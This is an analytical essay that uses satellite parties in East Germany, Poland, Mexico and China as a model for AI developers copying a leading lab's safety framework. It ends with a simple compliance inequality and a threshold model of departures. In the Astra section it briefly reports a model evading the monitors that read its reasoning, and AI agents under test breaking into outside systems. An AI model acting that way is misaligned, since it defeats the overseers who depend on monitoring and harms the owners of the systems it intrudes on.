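# Satellite parties as a model for AI developers that follow a leading lab's safety standards

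## What are bloc parties and AI safety frameworks?

A bloc party, or satellite party, is a legally separate political party that has no independent policy and accepts the direction of a larger, ruling party, called the dominant party. Several communist governments in Eastern Europe kept such parties alongside their own after the Second World War, and China's still does. An AI developer's safety framework is its published rules for testing its models for severe risks and for responding when a test shows danger. A leading lab is a developer whose safety rules others copy, join or have to obey. The main ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A follower is a developer of any size whose rules derive from a leading lab's.

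A satellite party and a follower each have their own name, officers and legal standing, but act on a policy that someone else worked out. Political scientists have decades of material on how this arrangement lasted and ended among parties. That material may help to explain AI developers, or the likeness may turn out to be superficial, so the analogy needs to be tested. The comparison concerns only structure and implies no moral likeness between AI companies and dictatorships.

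### Four features of a bloc party

A bloc party is legally a separate party. In East Germany, the best-known case, the Soviet occupation authorities licensed the Christian Democrats and the Liberal Democrats in July 1945 alongside the Communists and Social Democrats, according to *Blockpolitik und Blockparteien* (2009), a briefing from the German parliament's research service.

A bloc party also openly accepts the dominant party's "leading role". The East German Liberal Democrats acknowledged the ruling Socialist Unity Party's claim to lead in 1952. This acceptance is current doctrine in China, where the other parties accept the Communist Party's leadership mainly on "political principles, direction, and major policies", according to China Daily's report on a June 2021 government white paper. That wording leaves smaller matters open, so a party can be a satellite without taking instructions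 on everything.

A bloc party has its own constituency, usually people the dominant party has trouble reaching. Janda (1980), in *Political Parties*, described the audiences of East Germany's lesser parties: one communicated with farmers, one appealed to former Nazi party members and sympathisers, and one aimed at people who cared about civil liberties.

A bloc party has no independent policy. The East German farmers' party adopted the ruling party's programme in 1963 and, according to the Bundestag briefing, pursued no aims of its own after that.

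All four parts of the definition are necessary. A body without separate legal existence is a faction or a department of the ruling party. A party that does not accept anyone's leading role is an ordinary junior coalition partner, which bargains over policy and can vote against it. The dominant party has little reason to keep a party with no constituency. Janda judged the East German parties "clearly not autonomous organizations" but thought they still mattered to government as "transmission belts" that carried information to different parts of society.

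### The hegemonic party system

The usual name for a country with such parties is a "hegemonic party system". The Polish sociologist Jerzy Wiatr (1970), in *Political Parties, Interest Representation and Economic Development in Poland*, set it within a typology that he had worked out with Rajni Kothari. At one end are systems where two or more parties have a realistic chance of winning power. Next come those where several parties exist but one holds the lasting loyalty of most citizens and permanently governs. In a hegemonic system all the parties form a lasting coalition and accept one of their number as its leading force. Mono-party systems have only the one party. (Two further types cover countries where the military or some other force keeps parties from governing, and countries where a hostile government does not let them function at all.)

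Wiatr placed the hegemonic system midway between one-party rule and what the French political scientist Maurice Duverger had called a dominant party system. Duverger meant a party that keeps winning against real competitors but could lose, whereas a party that rules over satellites doesn't face that risk because its allies may not compete with it for power.

Kubát (2008), in *Jerzy J. Wiatr a jeho pojetí politiky ve středovýchodní Evropě*, notes that Giovanni Sartori, whose work on party systems became a standard reference, adopted the concept from Wiatr and developed it. Kubát also cautions that Wiatr belonged to Poland's ruling party from 1949 to 1990, and that the 1970 article exaggerated the "independence" and "important role" of the Polish satellite parties.

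It would be odd to drop the category for that reason, because the classification does not depend on how much influence the Polish parties really had.

The word "accept" in the definition is the bigger difficulty. A party may accept the arrangement because it benefits or because it fears the consequences of refusing, and the two kinds of party would behave differently once the pressure changed. Any developer that adopts another's safety rules could also have either motive.

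### One capability threshold, from test to release

METR, the research group that introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, compared those of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. Nine include conditions for stopping a planned release, and eight include conditions for halting development. The risks they most often address are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research.

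A single threshold shows how these parts connect. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its version of April 2025, has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before the company deploys it. A model that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too, whether or not the company plans a release. In cybersecurity, either of two abilities makes a model Critical:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
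- It can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model then in development. That doubt was enough for OpenAI to begin introducing isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access, and to pause internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls.

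OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further testing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the test material in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, it built a chain of exploits that ran commands on the host computer once a hardened browser opened a file. On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold.

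The safeguards had to cover both people misusing the model and the model acting without authorisation. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests. When testers tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and added monitors that can stop a task. It delayed parts of development and release while it did this work, and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

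The threshold did not cause every halt that summer. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused its largest planned training run after a security incident in which AI agents under test broke into outside systems. Astra was not involved.

The framework leaves much to judgement, since it requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership makes the final decision. When OpenAI released Astra, its *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor and sometimes managed to evade the monitors that read its reasoning when testers told it to. OpenAI released it anyway, citing other tests in which Astra broke safety restrictions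 less often. No one could have predicted that decision from the threshold's wording alone. Another developer could easily copy the wording but would still lack the testers, attack data and experience behind it.

### Delegated compliance

Delegated compliance means that a developer meets its safety duties by adopting a leading lab's rules instead of working out its own. It takes three forms, which give the leading lab very different amounts of control.

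A follower may copy a leader's text, including its thresholds and perhaps its phrasing. The leader need not agree to this or even know about it, and cannot control what the follower does next. The copy also becomes outdated when the leader revises the original. eWeek reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was already preparing another version of its framework, and a developer that had copied the April 2025 text would have to notice the change and decide whether to adopt it.

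A follower may instead join a body whose rules the leaders write, such as an industry association or a standards organisation. The follower then has a membership that it can lose. Rule changes apply to every member at once, and the follower may get some say in them, though probably less than the founders.

A follower may instead build its product on a leader's model under the leader's terms, in which case some of the safeguards come with the model. OpenAI, for instance, monitors Astra whenever outside customers use it with tools, and if a monitor flags a task that a customer runs through the API, the task stops. This happens even if the customer has no safety policy. The leader can also change the terms or withdraw access, but it has no such power over a developer that has only copied its safety framework.

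Followers match some of the four features of a bloc party better than others. They are separate companies, and many have their own customers, languages or industries that a leading lab serves less well. They lack an independent policy only in part, at most, because a follower that borrows its safety rules still chooses its own products, prices and research. Acceptance of a leading role is the weakest match. A company that signs a leader's terms of use accepts something like that role within a narrow field, but copying a threshold doesn't involve acknowledging a leader.

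Similar texts are also poor evidence of delegation. Two developers may arrive at much the same threshold because they each studied the same danger or because they are complying with the same law. METR found many shared elements among the twelve frameworks but still described each as a distinct approach. Better evidence of delegation would be borrowed wording, an acknowledged source, or a follower that cannot explain its choice of threshold.

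### How delegated compliance fails

The most visible failure is breakaway, in which a follower drops the leader's rules or replaces them with another's. Whether this happens depends a good deal on the follower's outside option, the best alternative it would have if it left. For a company that builds on the leader's model, that might be a rival's model of similar quality. A company that copied the leader's written rules may face nothing worse than some embarrassment if it leaves.

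In downward following, a leader loosens its rules and a loyal follower loosens its own in response. A dominant party intends its satellites to change course with it, but for safety the same behavior is a failure, and closer following makes it worse.

OpenAI's own framework contains a related mechanism. Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 revision allowed for the release of a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one; the company had earlier said that it would release nothing above "medium risk". This makes one developer's caution depend on another's, though it is not strictly downward following, because OpenAI is itself a leading lab and the trigger is a rival's release, whatever the rival's rules. In practice, downward following will be hard to prove, since two companies under the same commercial pressure may loosen their rules within weeks of each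 other without either copying the other. The order of events and any reason the follower gives can help show whether it copied.

A follower that complies only on paper keeps the text of the rules but never runs the tests, or runs them and ignores the results. This failure is the hardest to see from outside because the published framework doesn't change. The Astra case suggests that outsiders could look for dated test results, a named group that reviews them, and a release that the company delayed or restricted because of what it found. California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage that METR reproduces, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. A follower can use borrowed text to write and publish its framework, but it has to implement the framework itself.

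## How were satellite parties kept in line, and when did they break away?

East Germany's rulers had written acknowledgements of their leading role, but they also controlled who led each satellite party, which voters it could approach and how many seats it held. These controls took about seven years to build and then worked for nearly four decades, until they failed within a few months in 1989. Poland's ruling party also lost its satellites that year.

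### East Germany, 1945 to 1963

No party could operate in the Soviet occupation zone without a licence. The Soviet military administration announced on 10 June 1945 that it would allow "anti-fascist democratic" parties, and according to Weber, Müller and colleagues (1996) it turned some applicants down. The two non-socialist parties it admitted, the Christian Democrats (CDU) and the Liberal Democrats, were not yet satellites. Their leaders were experienced politicians from the years before Hitler, and both parties defended private property.

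On 14 July the four licensed parties formed a bloc. Its committee had five members from each party and made decisions by unanimous agreement, without voting. The Communists wanted this rule because it prevented the other parties from forming a coalition without them or against them. The rule also let any small party block a decision, but the Soviet authorities could put pressure on whichever party was refusing.

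The CDU's leaders felt this pressure early. Andreas Hermes and Walther Schreiber opposed the land reform, and the Soviet administration dismissed them in December 1945. Their successors, Jakob Kaiser and Ernst Lemmer, united the party around a "Christian socialism", and the party won about a quarter of the vote in the state elections of October 1946. The Soviets then dismissed Kaiser and Lemmer as well. (Weber and colleagues date this to 1948, but the Bundestag briefing and Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *60 Jahre CDU*, from the foundation linked to today's CDU, date it to 1947.) The foundation says these dismissals forced the party into line. The dismissals alone can't have been enough, because the CDU's executive did not accept the ruling party's leading role "without reservation" until July 1952.

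In April 1946, under Soviet pressure, the Social Democrats in the Soviet zone merged with the Communists to form the Socialist Unity Party (SED), which removed the Communists' strongest competitor. Two years later the SED and the Soviet authorities set about dividing the voters of the CDU and the Liberal Democrats by creating two more parties. The National Democratic Party recruited former officers, former Nazi party members and the middle class, and the Democratic Farmers' Party recruited in the villages. The leaders of both parties had been Communists before 1933. The SED supplied the National Democrats with organisers, publicity and money, and the Soviet administration approved one of the party's first posters, which carried the slogan "Against Marxism, for democracy".

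The new National Democrats competed with the Liberal Democrats for the middle class, and the new Farmers' Party gave rural voters an alternative to the CDU. A party that resisted the SED therefore risked being replaced by a more obedient one. Both new parties had joined the bloc by September 1948. So had the trade union federation, the first of several "mass organisations" that were officially non-partisan but had SED members in their main posts.

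From August 1949 the bloc's central decisions bound its regional and local committees. When the German Democratic Republic was founded that October, the parties and mass organisations joined a National Front, whose offices the SED ran. From 1950 the Front gave voters a single list of candidates, with the seats already divided among its members. For decades the SED had 127 deputies in the national parliament, the Volkskammer, and each of the four satellites had 52. The SED had no majority by itself, but nearly all the mass organisations' deputies also belonged to the SED and had to obey its party discipline, so it controlled a majority. Because the seats were fixed, the satellites had no electoral incentive to please voters.

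Leaders who cooperated received posts. Otto Nuschke of the CDU and Hans Loch of the Liberal Democrats became ministers and helped adapt their parties to SED rule. Hugo Hickmann, the CDU's deputy chairman, lost his position early in 1950, while the SED was organising mass demonstrations against politicians like him. The authorities arrested many others, including the Liberal Democratic minister Karl Hamann in 1952.

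Later the control became routine. A "Friendly Parties" department in the SED's Central Committee had to approve every important appointment and policy decision. The parties filled politically significant posts only if the Stasi, the secret police, had no objection, according to a 1987 Stasi paper quoted in Richter's *Zur Entwicklung der Ost-CDU im Herbst 1989*.

The Farmers' Party adopted the SED's programme in 1963, after pressure on its officials. It had been helping to collectivise agriculture since 1950, so the new programme probably changed little in practice. In East Germany, control over people, posts and seats came before the borrowed text. This order matters for the comparison with AI developers, because a developer that copies a leading lab's safety framework starts with the text.

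### What the satellites got in return

Satellite parties offered their members careers. About one in six members of the East German CDU (20,000 of 125,000) worked as full-time state officials or sat as deputies, according to figures from its 1982 congress. The parties also owned considerable property, published daily newspapers and employed large staffs. Their members could not do security work, however, and the ruling SED decided which social groups each party could recruit from.

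Some people joined a satellite party to keep their distance from the SED without openly opposing it. By 1987 the four parties had 469,000 members between them. These included convinced supporters and careerists, but also many people who wanted the SED to leave them alone.

The satellite parties did not get influence on policy. For four decades, the Volkskammer passed every law and economic plan unanimously, except for a March 1972 law permitting abortion in the first three months of pregnancy. Many CDU members opposed that law on religious grounds, and it passed with fourteen deputies voting against it and eight abstaining.

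*Legalizing First Trimester Abortions in the GDR* (1972), from German History in Documents and Images, includes a report on the reaction written for Albert Norden, the Politburo member responsible for the satellites. Church officials welcomed the dissent, and one preacher cited it as proof that East Germany practised free expression "at the highest level". Many CDU members were also pleased with the result, but some complained that the press had not reported which parties the dissenters came from. A Catholic member in Magdeburg was considering resigning over this. Another had warned beforehand that he would leave if the CDU's deputies did not oppose the law as a group.

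The law passed comfortably, so the SED lost nothing by the dissent and even gained a little credit with the churches. The episode was more awkward for the CDU, since it reminded members that their party could disagree but almost never did. The dissent led to nothing further for seventeen years. In 1980 Janda thought it "unlikely" that any of the four parties would mobilise opposition in the near future, and for most of a decade none did.

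### Poland, August 1989

Poland's ruling Communist party, the Polish United Workers' Party, had two satellites: the United Peasants' Party and the smaller Democratic Party. Early in 1989 the Communists negotiated with Solidarity, the trade union and opposition movement led by Lech Wałęsa. The two sides agreed on an election in which the governing side kept 65% of the seats in the Sejm, the lower house, and the opposition could compete for the other 35% and for a new Senate. In June Solidarity won 99 of the 100 Senate seats and all 161 Sejm seats open to it.

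The Communists and their allies were guaranteed 65% of the seats in the Sejm. The Communists had thought this made their position safe, but they reserved fewer than half of the Sejm's seats for themselves and left the rest of the 65% to their allies. Żebrowski points out in *Rola porozumienia „Solidarność”*, a study of the agreement that ended Communist rule, that they could then pass nothing without the satellites' votes.

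| Group in the Sejm | Seats | Old coalition | New coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communists | 173 | 173 | |
| United Peasants' Party | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| Democratic Party | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Catholic groups allied with the Communists | 23 | 23 | |
| Solidarity | 161 | | 161 |
| Total | 460 | 299 | 264 |

A majority of the full house required 231 votes, and the Peasants' Party could give either side enough to reach it. Solidarity and the Peasants' Party together had 237, while the Communists and all their other allies had only 223. The Democratic Party's 27 votes enlarged Solidarity's majority but were not needed to form it.

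The first signs of a break came on 19 July, when some satellite deputies opposed the Communist leader, General Wojciech Jaruzelski, and parliament elected him president by a single vote. The Peasants' Party was already privately exploring a change of sides. Kozłowski's *Kulisy powstania koalicji rządu Tadeusza Mazowieckiego w świetle dokumentów Obywatelskiego Klubu Parlamentarnego*, which draws on the minutes of Solidarity's meetings, reports that on 1 August Bronisław Geremek, who chaired Solidarity's deputies, told colleagues that the Peasants' Party would support a Solidarity candidate for prime minister if Solidarity put one forward. At the time, the Communists were pressing the Peasants' Party's deputies hard and offering them senior government posts. Solidarity's deputies disagreed and named no candidate.

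The next day the Sejm chose General Czesław Kiszczak, the Communist interior minister, as prime minister by 237 votes to 173. Encyklopedia Solidarności's *Kalendarium sierpień 1989* reports that 21 Peasants' Party deputies, three Democrats and five Communists voted against him. More than a quarter of the Peasants' Party deputies had rebelled, but Kiszczak still won easily. He now had to form a government.

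On 7 August Wałęsa publicly proposed a coalition of Solidarity and the two satellites. He had not asked Solidarity's deputies, who learned of it from a newspaper. Many of them disliked the idea, partly because Solidarity's farmers competed with the Peasants' Party for the same rural voters, and partly out of contempt for the satellites. The Wilson Center's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Presidium of the Citizens’ Parliamentary Club* (1989) record a late-night discussion on 16 August in which the deputy and newspaper editor Adam Michnik wanted to form a government "with the masters, not with the lackeys". He suspected that the Peasants' Party was still acting with Jaruzelski's approval. Geremek, who had preferred other plans, replied that the satellites' help was a way to break the Communist monopoly.

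The satellites' members were more enthusiastic. Local branches across the country sent resolutions in favour of Wałęsa's plan, and a quick poll of the Democratic Party's regional organisations found general support. The Communists tried to keep the two party leaders on their side. The Communist leader, Mieczysław Rakowski, asked Roman Malinowski of the Peasants' Party whether he wasn't afraid that officers would knock at his door one day. On 13 August official cars took Malinowski and Jerzy Jóźwiak, the Democratic leader, to a military resort, where Jaruzelski and Kiszczak offered their parties many important posts, but both men refused. Kiszczak then offered to step aside for Malinowski, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Parties Endorse Walesa as Premier*, Malinowski's party gave the idea virtually no support.

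Much of this comes from recollections that Wałęsa, Malinowski and Jóźwiak published for the agreement's 25th anniversary, and all three had reason to stress how brave the decision was. The minutes from 1 August are better evidence, because nobody wrote them with later readers in mind. They also show the Peasants' Party bargaining a week before Wałęsa's public offer, so the switch seems less sudden than it did to outsiders.

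The Peasants' Party and the Democrats left the Communist coalition on 16 August and signed an agreement with Wałęsa on the 17th. Kiszczak gave up trying to form a government two days later. On 24 August the Sejm elected Tadeusz Mazowiecki of Solidarity as prime minister by 378 votes to 4, with 41 abstentions, so most of the Communists voted for him too. The Peasants' Party received four ministries and the Democrats three. The Communists also received four, including defence and the interior.

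### East Germany, autumn 1989

The East German parties had no rival coalition to join, and they moved more slowly. Discontent among their members had been growing since at least 1986. In *Zwischen Gorbatschow und Wiedervereinigung*, Güth (2014) examined party and Stasi files from the Rostock district and found members of all four parties complaining about shortages, dishonest news and the gap between official claims and the real economy. Many wanted reforms like those of the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. About 80% of what the Liberal Democrats' grassroots reported upwards was critical, compared with about 40% in the CDU, 20% in the National Democrats and 5% in the Farmers' Party.

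These figures reflect only what members were willing to put in a report and what officials passed on, so they may understate unhappiness in the more obedient parties. Güth thinks they do for the National Democrats, whose members criticised the state in much the same terms as members of the other parties but whose leaders did not want to hear it. The Stasi had about 350 informers in the Rostock branches and considered the situation under control until March 1989. Even the critics kept to official channels until that summer.

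The Liberal Democrats' chairman, Manfred Gerlach, was the first satellite leader to call for reform in public. According to Hopper's *Old Parties in a New Germany* (2001), he asked for a freer press and a critical discussion of the country's direction in the summer of 1989. Gerlach was an unlikely reformer, since he had led the party since 1967 and had supported the expropriation of the last private firms in 1972.

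In the CDU the initiative came from four members who worked in the Protestant church. On 10 September they published a letter from Weimar that called for free elections, freedom to travel and more democracy inside the party. Party headquarters took two hours to plan how to stop it spreading. The four posted copies to every district association anyway, and branches all over the country began to discuss it. Gerald Götting, chairman since 1966, ordered their expulsion, but others in the leadership thought this would look bad and prevented it. The four were asking for a better position within the bloc. At a meeting on 26 September they assured the party that they had no wish to form an opposition and that they supported East Germany "on the basis of its socialist order".

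For the next month the CDU's leadership changed course only when the SED did. The SED began to offer "dialogue" on 11 October, and the next day Götting suddenly described the Weimar letter in the party press as a useful stimulus. On 16 October two regional chairmen drew applause when they told Götting that the CDU he thought he was leading no longer existed. He banned the applause and predicted that Soviet troops would soon change the situation. By 2 November he had resigned. Güth found that the Stasi had agreed to his removal in the hope of stabilising the country, so she dates the CDU's real break with the SED to the choice of his successor, which the SED could no longer control. The CDU chose Lothar de Maizière, a church official who had never held a party post.

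In November all four parties removed the SED's leading role from their statutes. When the bloc met on the 28th, de Maizière opened by moving that this should be its final session, and Egon Krenz, the new SED leader, asked the others to reject the idea. Every party except the CDU sided with Krenz, including the Liberal Democrats, who had been calling for reform since the summer, but the bloc never met again. The CDU and the Liberal Democrats both formally left it in early December.

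### Mexico in 1988 and China

Satellite parties also existed outside the Soviet sphere. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) governed from 1929 to 2000 with the help of small parties that supported its presidents and nominated its presidential candidates as their own, including the Authentic Party of the Mexican Revolution and the Popular Socialist Party. In 1988 these two parties instead nominated Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, a former PRI governor and the son of a famous president. Cárdenas had left the PRI after failing to open up the way it chose its presidential candidate, and he needed a registered party to run.

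The small parties could offer Cárdenas their registration, and he could bring them voters they had never attracted. He officially received about 31% of the vote to about 50% for the PRI's Carlos Salinas, though many Mexicans believed fraud had decided the result. The satellites had left a ruling party that was divided but still able to win, or at least to declare victory, and it kept the presidency for another twelve years.

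China's eight minor parties, all older than the People's Republic, have never broken away from the Communist Party. They have had painful reasons to be cautious. In 1957, after Mao had invited criticism, the Communist Party turned on its critics, including ministers from the minor parties. The Chinese leadership was openly divided during the mass protests of 1989, which might have given the minor parties a chance to break away. But the army obeyed orders to suppress the protests, and the Communist Party had no legal rival that a minor party could join.

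### Four explanations for leaving

Soviet power had created the East European satellite parties, so the loss of its backing is an obvious reason for their departure. In August 1989 the Soviet ambassador told Malinowski and Jóźwiak that Moscow would not interfere in Poland. The timing also supports this explanation. Solidarity had about 2.8 million members in the summer of 1989, a quarter of its strength in 1981, yet the satellites joined it only then, when the threat of Soviet intervention had faded. Götting's behaviour fits too, since he defended the old line for as long as he thought the troops would come.

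Satellite parties can break away without the dominant party losing a foreign backer, as they did in Mexico, where the PRI had none. In East Germany, the bloc lasted until the end of November 1989, although Moscow's restraint was public knowledge by August. The foreign backer supplied a credible threat of punishment, but a dominant party may have other sources of that threat. For AI developers, the question is who, if anyone, would punish a follower for dropping a leading lab's rules.

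A rival patron's offer best explains the breaks in Poland and Mexico. On 1 August the Peasants' Party told Solidarity that it wanted a Solidarity candidate to vote for. There was none, and nearly three-quarters of the party's deputies did not vote against Kiszczak. Two weeks later the whole party changed sides. Government posts alone can't explain the switch, because the Communists were also offering posts, and eventually the premiership. But only Solidarity could offer a government that was likely to get through parliament and have public support.

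The East German CDU left the bloc without such an offer. In October 1989 the West German CDU decided to look for reformers among the eastern party's ordinary members but to keep refusing contact with its leaders. Chancellor Helmut Kohl said he could not sit down with "such people". The western party kept its distance from de Maizière too, because he still talked of a democratic socialism. The Liberal Democrats had more encouragement. Otto Graf Lambsdorff, leader of West Germany's liberal Free Democrats (FDP), met Gerlach in November and urged him to take his party out of the bloc, which it left a few weeks later.

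Pressure from members best explains the East German CDU's break, since branches took up the Weimar letter against the chairman's orders and regional officials then turned against him. Polish members also pushed for a break, but their resolutions came after Wałęsa's offer, and the leaders had been negotiating before it. The Mexican decision looks like a bargain between party leaders and a candidate.

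Güth's figures also count against the idea that discontent among members determined which party left first. The Liberal Democrats' reports were twice as critical as the CDU's, but the party supported Krenz on 28 November and did not hold its congress on a new direction until February 1990, two months after the CDU's. Its members may have had less cause to revolt because their leaders were already asking for reform, whereas the CDU's chairman refused every concession and gave his members someone to revolt against. This is only a guess from two parties, but it suggests that a satellite whose leaders allow some criticism may stay longer than one whose leaders allow none.

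The dominant party was visibly weak in all three places where satellites left. The Polish Communists had lost an election badly and could not form a government. In East Germany, huge demonstrations and mass emigration had forced out the SED's leader, Erich Honecker, on 18 October. In Mexico, the PRI had split. This weakness explains the timing better than member discontent does, because East Germans had been complaining for years before the satellites there left.

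This explanation is easy to apply in hindsight, because a ruling party looks weak once its satellites have left. To be useful, it needs a sign of weakness that was visible beforehand. The Polish election result was one, and so was Honecker's fall, which came more than a month before the East German parties left the bloc. China in 1989 would then count as a case where the leadership looked weak for some weeks but proved not to be. Satellites may also have been watching each other, each waiting until enough others had moved, as threshold models describe.

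Four countries are too few to separate these causes properly, especially since two of them belonged to the Soviet bloc and changed in the same year. But the evidence suggests that the causes played different roles. Leaving became a reasonable risk only after the dominant party had lost some of its ability to punish, whether that ability came from Moscow or from its own strength at home. After that, a rival's offer could win over a whole party within days, as in Poland. Where no one made an offer, members had to replace their leaders first, which took longer. China has lacked all four conditions for most of its history, so any of the explanations would predict its parties' loyalty, and the Chinese case does not help to choose between them.

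### From one patron to another

Few of these parties were independent for long. The clearest cases are in East Germany, where every satellite party merged into a West German party within about a year of the Weimar letter.

The West German CDU changed its mind about the eastern party in early 1990. The East German government had moved the first free election forward from May to March, and polls suggested that the Social Democrats might win. The opposition groups that the West German CDU preferred had no national organisation, whereas the former satellite had offices almost everywhere. The West German CDU therefore backed both the eastern CDU and these groups in a joint alliance. It sent advisers, helped to write the programmes and made rapid unification the theme of the campaign. The alliance won 48.1% of the vote, including 40.9% for the eastern CDU, and de Maizière became prime minister.

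In November de Maizière had called socialism "one of the most beautiful visions of human thought". Güth concludes that he wanted neither his party's break with socialism nor the end of a sovereign East Germany, and gave way to outside pressure on both. The eastern and western CDU merged in early October. The Farmers' Party had already merged into the eastern CDU, although many of its roughly 80,000 members did not follow.

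The FDP's conditions for the Liberal Democrats were a new chairman, a new programme and a new name, and the party met all three on 9 February 1990. The National Democrats merged with the Liberal Democrats after winning 0.4% of the vote in March, and both joined the FDP that August. The takeover left the FDP with far more members in the east than in the west. Its membership rose from about 67,000 before unification to over 200,000 afterwards, and almost all the new members had belonged to the two satellites.

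The new western patrons, the CDU and the FDP, treated these members differently, which Hopper attributes to how the two parties worked. The CDU was large, decentralised and not very ideological, and it made room for easterners, though from 1991 it also pushed many former satellite officials out of their posts. The FDP was small and centralised, and its leaders thought a mass membership did not suit it. They removed inactive members and discouraged recruitment. FDP membership in the eastern states fell from about 107,000 at the end of 1990 to 26,000 four years later, while the CDU's fell from about 134,000 to 73,000 over five years. The FDP's share of the eastern vote in federal elections fell from 13.4% in 1990 to 4.0% in 1994.

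Unemployment and economic collapse also hurt the FDP, because it held the economics ministries, so its membership policy was only part of the reason. But former satellite members had little say in that policy. Another party was again making their decisions, though under much freer conditions, and most of them left because they now could.

If AI developers behave the same way, a follower that drops one leading lab's rules is more likely to adopt another's than to write its own. The parallel may not be that close, because the East German parties faced a national election within months and immediately needed money, staff and a respectable name. A developer that leaves a leading lab's safety framework may have no such deadline, and may decide to have no framework.

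Mexico's small parties kept more of their freedom. When Cárdenas's supporters founded the Party of the Democratic Revolution in 1989, the former satellites that had nominated him stayed outside it and kept their own registrations. The Polish Peasants' Party kept even more freedom. It joined Mazowiecki's government as a junior partner, but Solidarity needed the party's 76 votes to keep its majority. The party later became the Polish People's Party, which still exists.

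## Under what conditions does a follower keep to a leader's rules?

Most satellite parties stayed for as long as leaving looked dangerous, and left once the danger had faded or someone had offered them something better. A short inequality combines these considerations in a form that also suits AI developers. A follower keeps to a leader's rules when

*a* + *s* + *qL* ≥ *c* + *o*

The terms on the left favour staying and the terms on the right favour leaving:

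- *a* is the benefit of association. A little-known developer may win customers or investors more easily if its safety rules are recognisably those of a leading lab.
- *s* is the cost the follower saves by borrowing rules. To work out its own capability thresholds it would need specialists, test data and time.
- *q* is the chance that someone punishes the follower for breaking the rules, and *L* is what it then loses. The leading lab might cut off access to a model, a regulator might impose a fine, or a customer might cancel a contract.
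- *c* is the cost of obeying, which includes running the tests, building safeguards and delaying releases.
- *o* is the extra value of the outside option, after the follower has paid whatever that option costs.

A follower that stays and obeys gets *a* + *s* − *c*. A follower that leaves gets *o* but risks punishment, so on average it gets *o* − *qL*. Staying is at least as good as leaving when *a* + *s* − *c* ≥ *o* − *qL*, and rearranging this gives the condition.

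Suppose, for illustration, that *a* = 2, *s* = 3, *q* = 0.5, *L* = 4, *c* = 4 and *o* = 1, in arbitrary units. The left side is 2 + 3 + (0.5 × 4) = 7 and the right side is 4 + 1 = 5, so the follower stays. If a rival makes a better offer and *o* rises to 4, the right side becomes 8 and the follower leaves. The table shows two more cases, in which the leader changes its rules.

| Case | *a* + *s* + *qL* | *c* + *o* | Result |
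|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 7 | 5 | Stays |
| Outside option improves (*o* = 4) | 7 | 8 | Leaves |
| Outside option improves (*o* = 4), but the leader loosens its rules (*c* = 2) | 7 | 6 | Stays, with weaker rules |
| Outside option unchanged (*o* = 1), but the leader tightens its rules (*c* = 7) | 7 | 8 | Leaves |

When the leader loosens its rules, *c* falls and the follower stays, but both companies take fewer precautions. A follower's loyalty therefore doesn't guarantee a stable standard. A leader can also lose a contented follower by making its rules stricter. With the starting values, the follower stays only if *c* is 6 or less, so a leading lab that wants many followers has a reason to keep its rules easy to follow.

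This has a limit, because loosening may also reduce *a*. If customers valued the association because the leader was strict, they will value it less afterwards. In the table's third case, the follower would leave anyway if *a* fell by more than 1.

*L* is large for a company that builds on a leader's model. For a company that only copied a published text, *qL* is close to zero unless a law or a customer holds it to that text. If *qL* were zero and the other starting values were unchanged, both sides would equal 5, and even a small improvement in the outside option would lead the company to leave.

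Nobody can measure the condition's terms on a common scale, so once a follower has left, anyone can pick values of *c* and *o* that make the departure look sensible. The condition is more useful for predicting the direction of a change. If a rival's offer improves and nothing else changes, departures should become more likely. The condition predicts the right direction for Poland in 1989, where *q* fell when Moscow stood aside and *o* rose with Wałęsa's offer.

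The condition also assumes that followers act only on gains and losses. *The 'Velvet Revolution' and the Limits of Rational Choice Models* (Saxonberg, 1999) questions this assumption using the 1989 demonstrations in Czechoslovakia. These took place after working hours, and people rarely marched to them together from their workplaces, so organisers could not check who had come and neighbours could not punish those who stayed at home. People acting only on gains and losses would have left the risk to others, but huge crowds came. A developer may likewise keep expensive safety rules because its staff think they are right. One could treat that conviction as a reduction in *c*, but with enough adjustments of this kind, no evidence could ever show the condition to be wrong.

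### Why departures come in waves

Three of the terms depend on what other followers do. Each departure can make the association less valuable, make it harder for the leader to punish every follower that has left, and make the alternative more respectable. A follower that would never leave first may therefore leave once enough others have.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out the consequences. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does, which is the point where the benefits of acting begin to exceed the costs. (These thresholds count people or companies and have nothing to do with the capability thresholds in a safety framework.)

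Suppose ten followers each leave once a certain number of others have left, and these thresholds run from 0 to 9. The follower with threshold 0 leaves first, which prompts the follower with threshold 1 to leave, then the follower with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have gone. If the follower with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first follower would still leave, but the other nine would stay because each needs at least two departures.

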